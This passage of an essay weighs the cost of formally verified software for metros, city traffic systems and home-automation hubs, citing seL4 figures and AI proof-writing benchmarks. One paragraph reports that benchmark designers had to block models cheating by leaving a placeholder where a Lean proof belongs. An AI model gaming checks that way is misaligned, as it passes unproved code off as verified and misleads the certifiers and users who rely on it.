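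An insurer that wants to offer a lower premium for a certified home needs to know how often such homes suffer losses. The proof rules out some causes of loss, but nobody has records of how often its assumptions fail in ordinary homes. The monitors could eventually provide these records if residents agree to share the data.

### Twenty person-years for one kernel

seL4 is the best-known example of what a large proof costs. It is an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls access to a computer's hardware, with about 8,700 lines of C code. In 2009 Klein and colleagues reported that its proof had taken about 20 person-years, roughly nine of which went into tools and methods that other projects could reuse. With 220 working days in a year, the remaining 11 person-years come to a little over a quarter of a day per line.

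At that rate, a 500-line command checker for a home hub would take about 140 working days. If a specialist costs €150,000 a year, the proof would cost about €95,000. A simple checker should need less work per line than a kernel, so both figures are probably too high.

Changing verified code can be expensive too. The seL4 team spent about a person-year reverifying the kernel after one change that affected less than 5% of the code but had consequences throughout the proof. A hub maker that ships monthly updates couldn't afford that each time, so it would have to keep the proved part small and change it rarely.

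### Proofs written by AI

Proof writing is the part of this work that AI has made much cheaper. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues gave LLMs formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs, allowing five attempts on most tasks. The success rates were 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a tool for verifying Rust programs) and 27% in Lean. Tegmark cites the Dafny and Lean figures. Dafny and Verus pass much of the work to an SMT solver, whereas Lean needs a more explicit proof. The three sets of tasks also differed, so the languages alone may not explain the whole gap. Almost two-thirds of the Lean tasks came from a collection that the other two sets didn't include.

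Most of those tasks involved a single function. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) uses proofs about larger Rust systems. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 92% of its tasks, and on 87% of the 460 tasks whose original proofs needed helper lemmas (intermediate results). OpenAI's GPT-5 reached only 56%, even with a specially designed set of tools.

*Vero* (August 2026) is closer to what a supplier needs. Each of its 43 tasks requires an agent to write a collection of connected programs in Lean and prove them correct. The best set-up completed 27 tasks, and 10 were not completed by any set-up. The strongest agents satisfied more than 80% of individual specifications, but they often failed to find invariants that several parts of the program could share, or to keep the whole collection consistent.

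| Benchmark | What the AI writes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *A benchmark for vericoding*, September 2025 | Mostly single functions, with proofs | 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus, 27% in Lean |
| *VeruSAGE-Bench*, December 2025 | Proofs for Rust systems software | 92% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| *Vero*, August 2026 | Whole collections of programs, with proofs | 27 of 43 |

Newer models have appeared since the 2025 tests, so those scores probably understate what AI can do now. A small unlock check already looks well within reach. A complete hub is harder, partly because it handles several commands at once. *VerusWeave* (2026) addresses the limited coverage of such concurrent software in earlier Verus benchmarks. Its 75 short tasks and 17 longer ones measure whether agents can repair broken proofs, as a supplier would need to do after an update.

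In these benchmarks, the AI received the specification with the task. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of translated specifications by hand and found a few that allowed trivial solutions, comparable to an unlock check that always refuses. They also had to block known ways of cheating, such as leaving a placeholder where Lean expects a proof. A certifier would have to look for both problems.

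### Which costs remain

Only a third of the effort on the collision proof for New York's line 7 went into models and proofs, so two-thirds would have remained even if AI had done all the modeling and proving. AI may also help with the analysis and the documents, but someone who understands trains would still have to check them.

For home systems, the cost of visiting each home matters more. Suppose a hub maker spends three person-years on the specification, models and proofs, at the same €150,000 a year, and sells 100,000 hubs. That shared cost comes to €4.50 per home. A two-hour visit to measure heat loss and check the sensors, at €60 an hour, costs €120. If AI cut the shared cost by a third, the supplier would save €1.50 per home but still have to pay for the visit.

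A supplier can design the system to avoid most visits. During its first week, the hub could measure how fast the flat cools, and the resident could send photographs of the sensors. The model would need generous margins, because measurements from a mild week are a poor guide to how the flat cools on a freezing night with a strong wind. The monitor would then have to detect homes that fall outside those margins.

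Repairing proofs as part of maintenance gets cheaper, but new trials, security fixes and checks after a home changes cost money for as long as the service runs.

### Who can afford it

| | Main benefit | How often the system changes | What it could pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metro operator | Avoids a disaster and a closed line | Rarely, and under its own control | A full model, proofs and specialist staff |
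| City department | Fewer collisions and fewer disputes between suppliers | Whenever roads or services change | Requirements in contracts and an independent review |
| Maker of home hubs | Fewer claims and perhaps more sales | Often, through software updates | A proved checker, standard rules and remote measurements |
| Household | A small reduction in a rare loss | Whenever somebody adds a device | A few euros a year |

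For a metro operator, the decision is fairly easy. Ten person-years at €150,000 each cost €1.5 million, which is small compared with the price of a new signalling system. The operator also owns the track and employs the people who can confirm the assumptions.

A city department has less money for each junction and seldom employs verification specialists. But as a buyer, it can require every supplier to hand over its specification, assumptions and proofs in a form that an independent reviewer can check. Cities could also share the cost of common requirements, since conflicting green lights are dangerous everywhere. A shared model could save money, as ClearSy's reuse of its line 7 models suggests, but each city would still have to check its own streets.

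The hub maker can most easily afford the proof because it can spread the cost across many customers. But those customers can't tell a proved checker from a competitor's untested one, and they could cite a public certificate in court as a promise. A legal requirement or a lower insurance premium would give the maker a stronger reason to pay.

An individual certificate is rarely worth the price for a household. If it halves the yearly chance of a €5,000 loss from 1 in 500 to 1 in 1,000, it saves an average of €5 a year, so the €120 visit would take 24 years to pay for itself. The benefit is much larger for someone with dementia, who could be seriously hurt if the door opened at night. But that person may be the least able to pay or to judge the certificate, so the money would probably have to come from a care provider, an insurer or the state.
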